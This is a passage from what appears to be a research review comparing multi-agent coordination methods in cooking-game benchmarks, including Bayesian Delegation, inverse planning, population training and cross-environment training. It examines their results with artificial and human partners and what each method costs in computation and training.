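| Divide and Conquer | 71.6 | 61% | 13.1 | 67.2 | 67% | 4.9 |
| Greedy | 71.1 | 57% | 17.2 | 75.9 | 62% | 12.0 |

### What each ability contributes

Joint subtasks make the largest difference. Divide and Conquer, which lacks them, takes 36 more steps than Bayesian Delegation with two cooks and 33 more with three. Much of the gap comes from the kitchen where a counter separates the cooks. Divide and Conquer and Greedy both fail there because they have no plan for passing food across.

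That failure explains only part of the gap. If all of Divide and Conquer's two-cook games in the divided kitchen ran to the 100-step limit, it averaged about 57 steps in the other two kitchens, far more than Bayesian Delegation's overall average of 35.

The prior saves 15 steps with two cooks and 22 with three, judging by the difference between Bayesian Delegation and Uniform Priors. Learning from actions saves far fewer. With two cooks, Fixed Beliefs is only 2.3 steps slower than Bayesian Delegation, or about 6%. This difference could be due to chance, since its standard error is about 2.1 steps. A comparison within each kitchen and recipe would be more precise, because some recipes take much longer than others. With three cooks, the difference grows to 6.8 steps, which is about 16% of Fixed Beliefs' time and about 2.4 times the standard error.

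These two differences are the most direct measure of what inverse planning adds, since Fixed Beliefs lacks only that. They are small partly because the prior favours quick subtasks and so already reflects the cooks' positions. If one cook is next to the tomato and the other is next to the lettuce, their positions already suggest a good division of labour, and watching them move adds little information. Fixed Beliefs presumably also gets a new prior after each completed subtask, because the old one does not cover the subtasks that have just become possible.

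Learning matters more when the cooks' positions don't determine which subtask each should do. The salad in the divided kitchen is the clearest case. Neither cook can do every subtask alone, so they have to agree on one of the three assembly orders. If one cook wants to plate the lettuce first and the other wants to combine the lettuce with the tomato, two Fixed Beliefs cooks can agree only by luck. Bayesian Delegation cooks can revise their beliefs after seeing what the other does. They used different orders in different games, so their success did not depend on a preference for one order.

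Fixed Beliefs and Greedy cooks also get stuck when both are holding something. Suppose one has a plate and the other has the chopped lettuce. One of them must put theirs down for the other to pick up. If both put their objects down and then pick them up again, they often repeat this until time runs out. Bayesian Delegation cooks can break the cycle because one will yield to the other as long as the pair is making progress on a subtask.

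A similar problem occurs in narrow spaces. Two cooks who want to pass each other may keep stepping left together and then right together, without colliding or getting past. In two-cook games, Bayesian Delegation cooks made about one shuffle per game, compared with 2.6 for Fixed Beliefs and 17 for Greedy. With three cooks, Fixed Beliefs made no more shuffles than Bayesian Delegation, so the seven extra steps Fixed Beliefs took probably came from waiting or duplicated work.

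A third cook did not make Bayesian Delegation noticeably faster, because the recipes are short and only two subtasks are possible at the start of the salad, which leaves little for an extra cook to do. But a third cook slowed down teams using Uniform Priors, Fixed Beliefs or Greedy, and Bayesian Delegation avoided this. All five types performed about equally well when two cooks made the single-tomato recipe in the open kitchen, so Bayesian Delegation's abilities make a difference only when a task is hard to coordinate.

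### Mixed pairs

Wang and colleagues also paired cooks of different types that had never worked together. The table shows the average number of steps for each pair. The last column shows each type's average across its pairings with the other four types.

| | Bayesian Delegation | Uniform Priors | Fixed Beliefs | Divide and Conquer | Greedy | Mean with other types |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian Delegation | 35.3 | 36.6 | 38.3 | 59.1 | 58.9 | 48.3 |
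| Uniform Priors | 36.6 | 49.8 | 38.0 | 59.9 | 60.7 | 48.8 |
| Fixed Beliefs | 38.3 | 38.0 | 37.6 | 60.4 | 63.3 | 50.0 |
| Divide and Conquer | 59.1 | 59.9 | 60.4 | 71.6 | 70.6 | 62.5 |
| Greedy | 58.9 | 60.7 | 63.3 | 70.6 | 71.1 | 63.4 |

(The paper gives 50.4 steps for two Uniform Priors cooks in one table and 49.8 in the other.)

The means for the best three types are close, and with standard errors of about 0.8, Bayesian Delegation's lead over Uniform Priors could easily be chance. The means are also not quite comparable, because Bayesian Delegation's mean leaves out games with its own type, the best partner available, and the mean for Uniform Priors includes games with that partner. If we include each type's games with its own type, every type has the same five partners, and the means are 45.6 for Bayesian Delegation, 47.5 for Fixed Beliefs and 49.0 for Uniform Priors.

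A pair seems to need only one cook with a good prior to finish quickly. Two Uniform Priors cooks need about 50 steps, but a Uniform Priors cook needs only 37 or 38 with a partner that has the better prior. Whether learning helps depends on the partner. A Greedy cook finishes 4.4 steps sooner with Bayesian Delegation than with Fixed Beliefs, but a Fixed Beliefs cook gains nothing from the same change of partner (38.3 steps with Bayesian Delegation, 37.6 with Fixed Beliefs).

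Greedy and Divide and Conquer agents cannot plan joint subtasks, and no partner fully makes up for this. Every pair that includes one of them takes at least 58.9 steps on average.

These partners were unfamiliar only in a limited sense. The five types chose subtasks differently, but they all chose from the same list and used the same planner to move. The study had no agents trained by reinforcement learning to use as partners or for comparison, because Q-learning and deep Q-networks had failed on the full recipes. No people played alongside the agents.

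### A second run of the same test

*Resonating Minds* (2021) repeated the two-cook experiment with Wang and colleagues' own code. Bayesian Delegation took 36.5 steps on average, close to the original 35.3, and finished the whole recipe in 92% of games. The original 98% was the share of subtasks completed. Counting whole recipes is stricter, because a team that delivers the tomato but not the lettuce counts as a failure.

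The rerun also tested how much the results depend on the planner, which by default estimates Q-values by simulating up to 100 runs of up to 75 steps each. The table shows the results with less planning and includes HAICA, a faster agent that *Resonating Minds* introduced.

| Agent | Steps | Recipes finished |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian Delegation, full planning | 36.5 | 92% |
| Bayesian Delegation, two runs of up to 10 steps | 51.0 | 86% |
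| Bayesian Delegation, one run of one step | 77.1 | 53% |
| HAICA, best settings | 60.8 | 89% |
| HAICA, ignoring the partner | 71.4 | 76% |

Poor planning therefore reduces performance more than a lack of learning does. With the least planning, Bayesian Delegation is slower than Greedy was in the original study. The Q-values affect both the inference and the cook's own movements, so the test cannot show which of the two was impaired more.

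HAICA uses a simpler form of inverse planning. For each subtask the partner might have, it works out the action it would take itself and gives that action a probability of 90%. It then mixes its estimate of the partner's subtask into its own choice, with a weight between 0 and 1. With the best weights, it finished the salad more often than Bayesian Delegation in the two kitchens without a full divider, but it always did worse when the cooks had to make two separate dishes. The comparison somewhat favors HAICA, because the researchers tried every combination of weights in steps of 0.1 and reported the best pair for each kitchen and recipe.

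*Resonating Minds* also tested HAICA on soup orders in kitchens like those of Overcooked-AI. The results suggest that inferring a partner's subtask is most useful when only one cook knows the order. When both cooks knew which soup to make, taking the partner's subtask into account barely helped. In the easiest layout, it raised the score from 268.5 to 270.5. When only one cook knew, teams that ignored each other's subtasks did clearly worse, and using the inferred subtasks recovered most of the loss in four of the five layouts. The exception was the layout where one cook must pass ingredients to the other, which leaves the cook beside the pots little choice about what to do.

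In Wang and colleagues' kitchens, everyone knows the recipe, which may be another reason why learning from actions saved so few steps there.

*Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* tested an adapted version of Bayesian Delegation on the harder problem, in which the robot does not know which of 30 recipes the human is making. Many of the recipes begin with the same steps. The adapted version gave these shared steps too much weight and was slow to tell the recipes apart.

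Their own robot tries to create situations in which the human's next action will reveal the recipe. For example, when a salad and a stew share several ingredients, the robot fetches the remaining ones but does not put any in a container, so the human has to choose between adding the kale to the bowl and adding it to the pan. This robot identified the recipe earlier and more accurately than Bayesian Delegation. The method could in principle help infer subtasks too, but the researchers assumed that the human's goal stays the same throughout, whereas subtasks change.

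### Comparison with human observers

Wang and colleagues also tested whether Bayesian Delegation's beliefs resemble those of people watching the same cooks. They recruited 60 people online and kept the 45 whose answers to practice questions showed they understood the instructions. Each participant watched six scenes of two cooks and made 51 judgments.

The scenes paused at several points, and the screen showed the cooks' paths so far and the subtasks possible at that moment. Participants used sliders to rate how likely each explanation was, including the possibility that both cooks were working on the same subtask. Wang and colleagues turned each person's ratings into probabilities, averaged them over all 45 people and compared the averages with the beliefs of the five types of agent.

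Bayesian Delegation's beliefs correlated most closely with people's judgments. Learning from actions was especially important in scenes that were ambiguous at first. In one such scene, a cook takes a chopped tomato to a counter, and only the next few steps suggest that the cook is plating it. An agent with fixed beliefs cannot learn from those steps, though it finishes recipes almost as quickly as one that can.

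The value of 1.3 for β came from these same human judgments, so the study is not quite right to describe the predictions as made without any training on human data. One adjustable number is unlikely to account for the agreement across six varied scenes, but it gives Bayesian Delegation a small advantage over Fixed Beliefs and Greedy, which do not use β to interpret actions. A fairer test would keep β at 1.3 and use new scenes.

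Individual participants may also have disagreed in ways that the averages do not show. Their task was easier than a cook's, because the screen listed the possible subtasks and they could watch without acting. The experiment therefore supports Bayesian Delegation as a model of how onlookers interpret two artificial cooks. It does not test whether the algorithm can infer what a human cook is doing, or whether a human would find it a good partner.

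### The dog and the shepherd

Nine years earlier, Nguyen and colleagues tested CAPIR with human players. Twenty graduate students played five levels of the ghost-hunting game as the shepherd. They played each level twice in random order, once with CAPIR controlling the dog and once with an expert player from the research team controlling it. The students did not know which was which. After each level, they said which dog had been more useful, or that they could not tell.

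The shepherd needs the dog's help in this game. The maze has three ghosts, and a ghost usually runs away when a player comes within four steps. The shepherd has to be three steps away to hit it, so the players need to block its escape from both sides. With a dog that moved at random, the shepherd often chased ghosts around obstacles until the 300-step limit, or won only because the ghosts had wandered into dead ends.

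On the first three levels, students rated CAPIR at least as good as the expert more than half the time, and they finished about as quickly with either. On the fifth and largest level, less than a third preferred CAPIR, but more than half either preferred it or saw no difference. Games on that level took only 4.3% longer with CAPIR than with the expert.

CAPIR did less well on Level 4. The level has a path that could lead to any of the three ghosts, and CAPIR's dog started each game by treating all three as equally likely targets. When a student took that path, the dog needed several turns to work out the target, while the expert closed in on the right ghost sooner. Completion times were longer and more varied with CAPIR. When the student took a different path, the dog helped efficiently and got good ratings.

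A better prior might have reduced this problem. Wang and colleagues' cooks took 15 more steps when they started with equal probabilities. A dog could start by assigning a higher probability to the ghost that the shepherd can reach soonest. That would help only if players tend to go for the nearest ghost first, which the trial did not examine.

Matching an expert is a demanding standard, and hiding the dog's controller made the ratings more trustworthy. But the trial does not show how much the inference contributed, because CAPIR also had a precomputed plan for cornering each ghost. The students never played with a dog that had those plans but did not infer their target. A dog that always went for the ghost nearest the shepherd might have done nearly as well on the simpler levels.

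### Later tests with people

*Goal Inference Improves Objective and Perceived Performance in Human-Robot Collaboration* (Liu, Hamrick and colleagues, 2016) makes the comparison that the CAPIR trial lacks. A human and a virtual robot play an online game with five or six subtasks scattered over a flat area. Either player can complete some subtasks alone, but others need both players at once, so whoever arrives first has to wait. The human clicks on a subtask to send an avatar there, while the robot heads for a subtask of its own.

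Each of the 196 participants included in the analysis played with three robots:

- The fixed robot makes one plan at the start and changes it only when it no longer works.
- The reactive robot makes a new plan each time the human reaches a subtask.
- The predictive robot makes a new plan while the human is still on the way.

For half the participants, the predictive robot inferred the human's subtask from the avatar's movement, using Bayes' rule and a softmax model like the one in Bayesian Delegation. For the other half, the program gave the robot the human's destination. In both cases, the robot then planned the rest of the game as if the human would act optimally after the current subtask.

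The table shows how much time each change saved per game and how much it raised participants' ratings of the robot on a seven-point scale.

| Change | Time saved | Rise in rating |
|---|---|---|
| From fixed to reactive | 0.52 seconds | 0.72 |
| From reactive to predictive, inferred subtask | 0.47 seconds | 0.91 |
| From reactive to predictive, known subtask | 0.69 seconds | 1.44 |

Inferring the human's subtask saved about two thirds as much time as knowing it, although the inference was wrong 27% of the time on average and 41% of the time in the hardest layout. It also reduced wasted effort, since the human and the robot went for the same single-player subtask 8.6% of the time, compared with 14.6% when the robot was reactive. Participants preferred the predictive robots, and this preference grew as they gained experience with them.

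Mistakes probably did little harm because the robot kept updating its plan and heading the wrong way could add only a short distance to its path. A cook who picks up the wrong object, by contrast, may block the whole recipe.

This is good evidence that inferring a person's current subtask can help the pair, because the reactive and predictive robots differ only in when they learn what the human is doing. It is weaker evidence about inverse planning from human movement, because the participants chose the subtasks but did not steer the avatar. The program moved the avatar along a curve that started off to one side, partly so that the robot would sometimes guess wrong. People who control their own movements may hesitate, turn back or take habitual detours, and the study did not test how the robot would handle this. Liu and colleagues planned a further experiment in which people would use the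 arrow keys.

In other tests with people, the goal lasts for the whole task. Fern and colleagues found that their assistant substantially reduced the effort people needed in two game-like environments. *NOPA* (Puig, Shu and colleagues, 2023) combines inferring such a goal with helping on individual subtasks. Its helper works in a simulated home, where someone may be setting a table or filling a dishwasher. A neural network proposes 20 possible goals, and a planner predicts what the person would do next under each. The helper then rejects any goal whose plan does not include the person's latest action.

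The helper chooses a subtask by weighing how likely it is to be needed, how much time the help would save and how much effort it would take. If it knows that the person needs plates but not which table they are for, it can hand over the plates instead of guessing. It can also put things back if they turn out to be unneeded. With a simulated person, the helper saved significantly less time when Puig and colleagues removed inverse planning, because nothing then checked the network's proposals for mistakes.

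Ten people then controlled the main character in 40 trials, working alone or with one of three helpers: the full version, one that relied on the network's most probable goal, or one that picked a goal at random. The helpers ranked in the same order as they had with the simulated person. The full version's performance did not differ significantly between real and simulated people, but a test on ten tasks could easily miss a moderate difference. People did not try the version without inverse planning, so the contribution of inverse planning with real people is unknown.

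In *Mutual Theory of Mind in Human-AI Collaboration* (2024), people play a version of Overcooked with an agent based on a large language model. The researchers can switch the agent's theory-of-mind module on or off. The module reads the game's history and describes the human's tendencies, habits and plans in words. It does not use inverse planning, and it runs only once every 75 time steps, so a player may move on to another subtask between runs.

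The closest Bayesian Delegation has come to a human trial is still the demonstration in which one of the researchers cooked with a physical robot. More recent work on inferring subtasks in kitchens has not provided a human trial either. Goel and colleagues tested BayesBeliefAgent only with artificial partners, and leave human partners who change strategy during a game to future work.

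## What each kind of partner costs to build and train

*Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (Jha, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes inverse planning methods as needing less experience than learned ones. It adds that they need heavy computation during the task and that people must specify the possible goals in advance.

Sample efficiency measures only how many steps an agent must practise before it can do the job. A fair comparison must also include the computation the agent uses while acting, the data people provide, and the knowledge a designer writes in by hand.

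### Inverse planning without practice

Agents that use Bayesian Delegation need no training, but they need a lot of computation during the game. Wang and colleagues ran each two-cook game on one processor core, which took roughly three hours and up to 15 GB of memory. That is nearly two minutes per time step in a game of the maximum 100 steps, and about five minutes per step in a typical game of 35, which is longer than a human partner would wait. The three-hour figure covers all five types of agent in the study, so the time for Bayesian Delegation alone could be somewhat different.

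Much of that time probably goes into simulation. The planner may simulate 100 runs of 75 steps each, or 7,500 steps, to make one plan. An agent that made five such plans at every step of a 35-step game would simulate up to 1.3 million steps. These steps aren't counted as practice because they take place inside the planner, but agents trained in Overcooked-AI also practise only in a simulator. They do so before the game, and the trained network keeps what it has learned, while Bayesian Delegation simulates during the game and starts planning from scratch in the next one.

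The planner also needs a correct simulator. This is easy to write for the grid kitchens, which have only seven types of object and three rules for combining them: a knife chops food, two foods can be combined, and a plate or a cook can hold an object. The designer also supplies the recipe, the penalty for each move and the planner's starting bounds. A real kitchen would need many more rules, such as how tomatoes roll and how long pans stay hot, and the planner would make bad plans wherever a rule was missing.

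Bayesian Delegation also uses a little human data. Wang and colleagues fitted β to 2,295 human judgments and used the same β in every kitchen.

CAPIR does most of its computation before the game, leaving only quick look-ups and belief updates during play. With a million states per ghost and 16 possible pairs of moves in each state, the program must store about 16 million Q-values per ghost. Because such tables take so long to build, Nguyen and colleagues suggest using functions to approximate them instead.

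BayesBeliefAgent needs no practice in Burrito either, but it relies heavily on hand-written knowledge. Goel and colleagues gave it six possible roles for the partner, 27 high-level actions, rules for when each action is possible, and a controller that carries out the actions. The prompt explains both recipes and includes advice, such as treating a fire as urgent. The agent also depends on a large language model, and counts of game steps don't include the text used to train that model.

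### Practice for trained partners

Each of the 12 artificial partners in Goel and colleagues' tests was trained for 3 million steps, which is 1,250 full games of Burrito, or about 83 hours of play at normal speed. These partners only had to cook competently and show a preference, such as avoiding the washing-up, and did not have to adapt to anyone.

Agents meant to work with unfamiliar partners often need more training. An influential early method is Fictitious Co-Play, which Strouse and colleagues introduced in 2021. It trains several agents separately by self-play and saves a copy of each at an early, a middle and a final stage. A new agent then trains with all these copies, which no longer learn. The early copies stand in for unskilled partners.

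Three newer methods change what varies during training. *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* (Jha, Carvalho and colleagues, 2025) trains one agent by self-play in a huge number of kitchens. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) varies both the kitchens and the partners. *POPGEN* (Teiletche, Ryu and colleagues, 2026) keeps to one kitchen but has a language model write the partners as short programs.

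| Method | Agent's own practice | Training partners | Practice for the partners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play in one kitchen, as run by Jha and colleagues | 3 billion steps | Copies of itself | None |
| Fictitious Co-Play, as run by Teiletche and colleagues | 4 million steps | 12 copies from 4 agents | 4 self-play runs |
| PopGen | 4 million steps | 4 programs | None |
| Self-play across many kitchens | 3 billion steps | Copies of itself | None |
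| Varied partners across many kitchens | 3 billion steps | Early, middle and late copies of 6 agents | 18 billion steps |

At Burrito's pace of ten steps a second, 3 billion steps would take about nine and a half years. Jha and colleagues' fast version of Overcooked runs 10 million steps a minute on a single graphics processor, which cuts the time to about five hours. Zhang and colleagues report around 30,000 steps a second, so 3 billion steps would take them a little over a day. Their full method needs 21 billion steps, or about eight days on one processor, though the six partners can train at the same time.

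Five hours of training is not much more than the three hours that Wang and colleagues needed for one game. The hardware and the kitchens are too different for a direct comparison, but a fast simulator can run billions of practice steps in little time. Inverse planning saves the most time where practice would have to take place in the real world. However, its planner needs a model of that world, and a designer whose model is good enough for planning could also use it for training.

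None of the methods in the table trains on human data, but Carroll and colleagues trained an agent with a clone of human players, which required about 16 recorded games for each kitchen. Zhang and colleagues used 12 to 19 of these recordings per kitchen, each about 1,200 steps long, but only to build stand-ins for humans in their tests. The recordings contain far fewer steps than the 3 billion used in simulation, but they are harder to get because people have to play in every new kitchen.

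Trained agents use hand-written knowledge too, mostly in their rewards. In Teiletche and colleagues' version of Overcooked, the players are rewarded for every completed subtask, so someone had to define the subtasks. Goel and colleagues rewarded their test partners for events such as grilling meat (+20 points). To create a preference, they set the reward for washing a plate to either +20 or −30. Inverse planning is therefore not the only approach that uses a list of subtasks, although a trained agent does not need the list when it acts.

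No study appears to have compared the two approaches on the same task with the same budget. Goel and colleagues came closest by testing BayesBeliefAgent and agents trained by reinforcement learning in the same Burrito kitchens, but they compared only scores, not the resources needed to reach them. Wang and colleagues tried Q-learning, but it failed within a budget they do not specify. Lin and colleagues' trained policy combines the two approaches, since it takes a belief from inverse planning as its input. Bayesian Delegation needs no practice, but nobody has shown that it takes fewer resources overall.

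### What a new kitchen costs

A method that takes a lot of work to set up may still be worthwhile if the same set-up works in many kitchens. The table compares what a designer would have to do after moving the pots and counters, and after changing the task.

| | Same job, new layout | New recipe or job |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian Delegation | Supply a new map | Write the recipe and rules for any new objects |
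| CAPIR | Recompute the tables | Model the new subtasks and compute their tables |
| BayesBeliefAgent | Supply a new map | Write new roles, actions, controllers and instructions |
| Agent trained in one kitchen | Train again | Train again, usually with new rewards |
| PopGen | Train the agent again, perhaps with the old partners | Generate new partners and train again |
| Agent trained across kitchens | Nothing, if the new layout resembles the training layouts | Write a new generator and train again |

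Bayesian Delegation is the most flexible of these partners. Wang and colleagues used the same algorithm in all nine combinations of kitchen and recipe without adjusting it. But the computation it needs per game does not fall with experience, and the planner has more states to search in a larger kitchen.

An agent trained in one kitchen may fail after a small change to the layout. Jha and colleagues show the same problem in a game where two players start on opposite sides of an empty grid and earn a reward when each stands on a different one of two green squares. Agents trained by self-play tend to settle on a habit, such as red going up and blue going down. Two agents from separate training runs may have opposite habits, so both go to the same square. Fictitious Co-Play helps, because an agent that has trained with partners of both habits can learn to go to the square its partner doesn't.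 But when the researchers moved the squares and the starting positions, agents trained this way also did badly.

In Overcooked, Zhang and colleagues trained five single-kitchen methods, including Fictitious Co-Play, separately for each of the five standard layouts. The agents failed in 100 other layouts. Retraining takes more compute with a population method because the partners have to learn the new kitchen before the agent can train with them.

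### Training across many kitchens

Jha and colleagues' solution, Cross-Environment Cooperation, still trains the agent through self-play but changes the kitchen in every game. In the game with the green squares, a habit such as "red goes up" stops working once the squares can be anywhere, so the agent has to learn something more general, such as watching where the other player is heading.

This agent never trained on the original arrangement of the squares. When tested on it with agents from other training runs, it scored 0.931, where a perfect partner would score 0.955. It also did well on 100 further arrangements. Its training took no more computation than ordinary self-play on one arrangement.

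For Overcooked, they wrote a generator that can produce about 10^17 kitchens. It starts with the walls of one of the five standard layouts, places the onions, plates, pots and serving points at random, and may rotate the room. It puts essential objects within reach so that every kitchen is usable. If a game lasts 256 steps, as in Zhang and colleagues' later study, 3 billion steps are about 12 million games. An agent therefore sees at most about one in ten billion of the possible kitchens, so it cannot memorise them.

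Jha and colleagues found that training agents in varied kitchens helped them work with new partners more than training them with varied partners did. Agents trained in varied kitchens also worked well with people. If this result holds generally, a designer can replace the population of partners with a generator of environments and train only one agent.

The new kitchens have the same wall plans, onion soup recipe and action effects as the old ones. The tests therefore show that an agent can cope with a pot in an unexpected place, but not that it could cope with a different floor plan, let alone a knife or a salad. Bayesian Delegation can handle salads once someone has written the recipe, whereas an agent trained on onion soup would have to train again with a generator that includes salads.

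### Varying the partners as well

Copies of one agent can still share some habits when the kitchen changes. With two green squares in random places, they could still agree that red always takes the higher one. Zhang and colleagues found this kind of problem in a foraging game where two agents must meet at one of two goals and stay there. Agents trained by Cross-Environment Cooperation handled new goal positions well but did worse with partners from other training runs.

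Zhang and colleagues' method, Cross-Environment Co-Play, first trains six agents by self-play across many kitchens. It then trains a new agent, also across many kitchens, with copies of those six saved early, midway and late in their training. When both the partner and the goal positions were new, this agent scored about twice as much as the one trained without varied partners.

The six partners had different habits. In one Overcooked kitchen, some started walking clockwise and others anticlockwise in the same situation. An agent that trains with both kinds has to be ready to go in either direction.

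Combining the two sources of variety is hard. Jha and colleagues had tried it with a standard network and got poor results. Zhang and colleagues also trained the agent to predict the next state of the game, and performance dropped clearly when they removed this second training task.

In Overcooked, Zhang and colleagues' agent beat the single-kitchen methods on average across the five standard layouts, even though the other agents had trained on exactly those layouts and it had not. It also outscored the agent from Cross-Environment Cooperation in the 100 other kitchens, and it did better than the alternatives with human partners in two layouts.

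The extra variety takes seven times as many training steps as self-play across kitchens (21 billion against 3 billion). Divided among the 100 unseen kitchens, the 21 billion steps come to 210 million each, a fourteenth of what Jha and colleagues used to train an agent for a single kitchen. Training across kitchens therefore largely removes the need to retrain when a familiar kitchen is rearranged. However, the 100 kitchens came from the same kind of generator as the training kitchens, so the result is little evidence of how well this works in less familiar ones.

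### Partners written as programs

Most of the computation in a population method goes into training the partners. PopGen avoids that training by having a language model write each partner as a short Python program. The model first proposes more descriptions of players than it needs, such as a cook who specialises in carrying onions to the pot, and then selects and merges the best. It then writes a program for each remaining description that plays the game in that way.

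A second model checks whether the program plays as described. If the program often doesn't, a third model identifies the problem and the first model writes the program again, up to five times in the reported tests. The agent then trains with the finished programs, and is paired more often with those it does badly with.

Writing one program takes 8.1 seconds on average. The alternative that Teiletche and colleagues tested, in which the language model writes a reward and an agent trains on it, takes 2,879 seconds, or about 48 minutes. Checking a program adds about ten seconds per test game, but this is still much faster than training. The programs also behaved as described more often, in 66% of test games across four environments, compared with 43% for the trained partners.

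In Overcooked, agents trained with PopGen's partners earned an average of 121 points with four scripted partners they had not met. The next best method, CoMeDi, earned 86. CoMeDi trains each new partner to cooperate badly with the earlier ones, so that the partners develop different habits. The scores varied widely between training runs, and PopGen's lead came mainly from one of the four partners:

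| What the scripted partner does | PopGen | CoMeDi | Fictitious Co-Play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loads onions and starts the pot | 341 | 81 | 150 |
| Only loads onions | 36 | 11 | 12 |
| Fetches a dish and serves | 53 | 141 | 0 |
| Waits at the pot, then serves | 53 | 112 | 0 |

With the two partners who only serve, PopGen's agents did less than half as well as CoMeDi's. Fictitious Co-Play's agents scored nothing with them because they never loaded an onion. Their training partners had done little except load onions, and hardly ever delivered a soup even when playing with copies of themselves. If those training partners practised for only a few million steps, they may have needed longer. Agents in the studies with many kitchens practised for 750 times as long as the 4 million steps here, so these results may be a poor guide to what a well-trained population can do.

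Variety among the partners mattered more than their number. Teiletche and colleagues always used eight partners but varied how many different programs were among them. With only one or two different programs, every agent failed completely with at least one of the scripted partners. Adding a fourth program raised the average score by 34%, and adding more programs raised it only a little further.

PopGen makes partners easy to produce, but the agent still has to practise with them. Teiletche and colleagues trained and tested in a single Overcooked kitchen, a large room, so they did not address retraining. Someone could place partners written as programs in generated kitchens, which would avoid the 18 billion steps that Zhang and colleagues used to train partners. The programs would have to work in any layout, and nobody has tested whether they do.

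### Making inference cheaper

The simplest way to speed up inverse planning is to simulate fewer steps per plan. When *Resonating Minds* reran Bayesian Delegation with 20 simulated steps per plan instead of 7,500, games were about 40% longer, but the cooks finished nearly as many recipes. Such short plans may be a good choice for a partner who has to respond within a second.

Another option is to train a neural network to imitate the inference. A designer would run the full calculation on many simulated games, record the belief it produces at each step, and train the network to produce the same belief from the same history. *Neural Amortized Inference for Nested Multi-Agent Reasoning* (2024) develops this idea for agents that reason about each other's reasoning. The approach moves the computation from play to training, much as CAPIR's tables do. It also has the main weakness of trained agents,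 since the network may be wrong in kitchens unlike the ones it learned from.

A third approach uses no planner. In *Modeling Others' Minds as Code*, Jha and colleagues present ROTE, which explains a person's behaviour with a short program instead of a goal. A language model reads the actions so far and writes many candidate programs, such as "if the pot has fewer than three onions, fetch an onion; otherwise fetch a dish". ROTE then uses Bayes' rule to give each program a probability, and is meant to favour shorter programs.

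The likelihood takes very little compute because there are no Q-values to work out. A program predicts one action, which gets a probability of 1 − ε, and the other actions share the remaining ε equally. With six actions and an ε of 0.1, the predicted action has a probability of 90% and each of the others 2%. Each time one program predicts the action correctly and another doesn't, the odds shift by a factor of 45 in favour of the first. A program can also cover several subtasks in a row, so the belief would not need to restart whenever the partner finishes one.

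Jha and colleagues tested how well ROTE, AutoToM and behaviour cloning predicted the next actions of people and programs moving coloured blocks around a grid. In AutoToM, a language model proposes goals and beliefs, and inverse planning weighs them. ROTE was more accurate than the other two methods and about as accurate as human observers. It was slower than behaviour cloning for a single prediction because it first has to write programs that model the observed behaviour. After that it only has to run them, so its computing time grew orders of magnitude more slowly than AutoToM's over a long series of predictions.

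After observing an agent for 20 steps in one grid, ROTE could also reuse the programs it had written to predict the agent's next ten actions in a different grid. These predictions were less accurate than in the original grid but more accurate than those of the other methods.

The test suited programs well, however. The artificial agents in the grid were ten hand-written programs, and the human players were told to act out the same ten routines. People choosing their own subtasks might behave much less regularly. ROTE was also clearly worse than human observers at predicting some purposeful behaviour, such as moving all the pink blocks to a corner, which is the kind of behaviour most like a kitchen subtask. It did better than AutoToM in a simulated home, where artificial agents did chores under uncertainty, but there it predicted only which of 19 high-level tools an agent would use next.

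AutoToM also differs from Bayesian Delegation, which has a fixed list of subtasks and a planner built for small kitchens. Jha and colleagues measured only predictions, not whether an agent that used ROTE would be a better partner. Such an agent would also have to detect when its partner drops a routine, and use more compute to generate new programs each time.

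## Performance with unfamiliar partners

### Private conventions

Agents that learn together by self-play often settle on conventions that unfamiliar partners do not share. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Ni, Stepputtis and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a signalling game. In each of 16 rounds, Alice sees a number from 1 to 4 and sends Bob a letter from A to D. The pair gains a point if Bob guesses the number and loses one if he guesses wrong. Either player can sit out a round for no points. Bob then learns the true number.

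One pair may learn to use A for 1, B for 2, C for 3 and D for 4, while another pair swaps B and C. Each code works perfectly within its own pair. There are 24 such codes, and two picked at random agree on one number on average. If Bob sticks to his code with a randomly chosen Alice, he guesses right a quarter of the time and loses eight points over the game, whereas he would gain 16 with the Alice he trained with.

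Bob could infer a new Alice's code from the numbers he sees after each round. But when Ni and colleagues trained a single Bob with more and more Alices, he increasingly used one fixed strategy.

In *NestRL*, Biswas, Kalwar and colleagues (2026) measured how much private conventions reduce success with unfamiliar partners, using a version of Overcooked with three possible salads. Each salad needs one ingredient from each player's side, so the players must choose the same salad without talking. Agents from nine training runs succeeded every time with the partner they had trained with, but only 18.75% of the time with partners from other runs. Even agents that had settled on the same salad often failed together, so their conventions must have covered more than the choice of salad.

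An agent that uses inverse planning gets its expectations from the task, which leaves less room for arbitrary habits. But it also assumes a list of subtasks and a planner that a stranger may not share. Wang and colleagues' study did not test this with its mixed pairs, because all the cooks had the same list and planner.

### Early tests

In 2019, Carroll and colleagues tested their agents with 60 people. The agent trained with a clone of human players scored significantly higher than agents trained by self-play or in a population. In 2021, Strouse and colleagues showed that an agent could do well with people without training on human data. In their study with 114 people, Fictitious Co-Play agents outscored self-play agents and agents trained with human clones, and participants preferred them as partners.

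Average scores can hide failures in unusual situations, however. Knott, Carroll and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents*, therefore borrowed the idea of unit tests from software engineering. They placed agents in situations where the right response is obvious to a person:

- Someone has left a finished soup on the counter, and the agent should deliver it.
- The partner is carrying a soup and refuses to change course, so the agent should step aside.
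- The partner has stopped playing, so the agent should take over its work.

None of the agents that Knott and colleagues trained by reinforcement learning scored above 65%. Agents passed more tests when they started their training games from situations in games between people, but their average score with simulated partners stayed the same or fell.

To check the tests, the researchers also ran them on a hand-designed planner, which lists the remaining subtasks, can infer which one its partner is working on, and chooses one for itself. In its most capable configuration, it passed 86% of the tests with unusual kitchens, 95% of those with awkward partners, and 75% of those that should require memory of what the partner did earlier. This suggests that explicit planning helps in unexpected situations. But the same researchers wrote both the planner and the tests, and they did not measure how much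 the inference contributed. They also thought the planner might do worse than trained agents in ordinary games.

### BayesBeliefAgent against trained agents

Goel and colleagues made the closest comparison between an agent that infers subtasks and agents trained for unfamiliar partners. They tested BayesBeliefAgent, which interrupts itself when its partner's actions contradict its belief, against two trained agents, GAMMA and TALENTS. GAMMA, the method from *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents*, uses a network to generate varied training partners. TALENTS also generates its training partners, and it estimates its current partner's strategy type during the game.

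All three played with the same 12 artificial partners in three Burrito kitchens. Each score in the table is an average over four partners and five random seeds, followed by the standard deviation.

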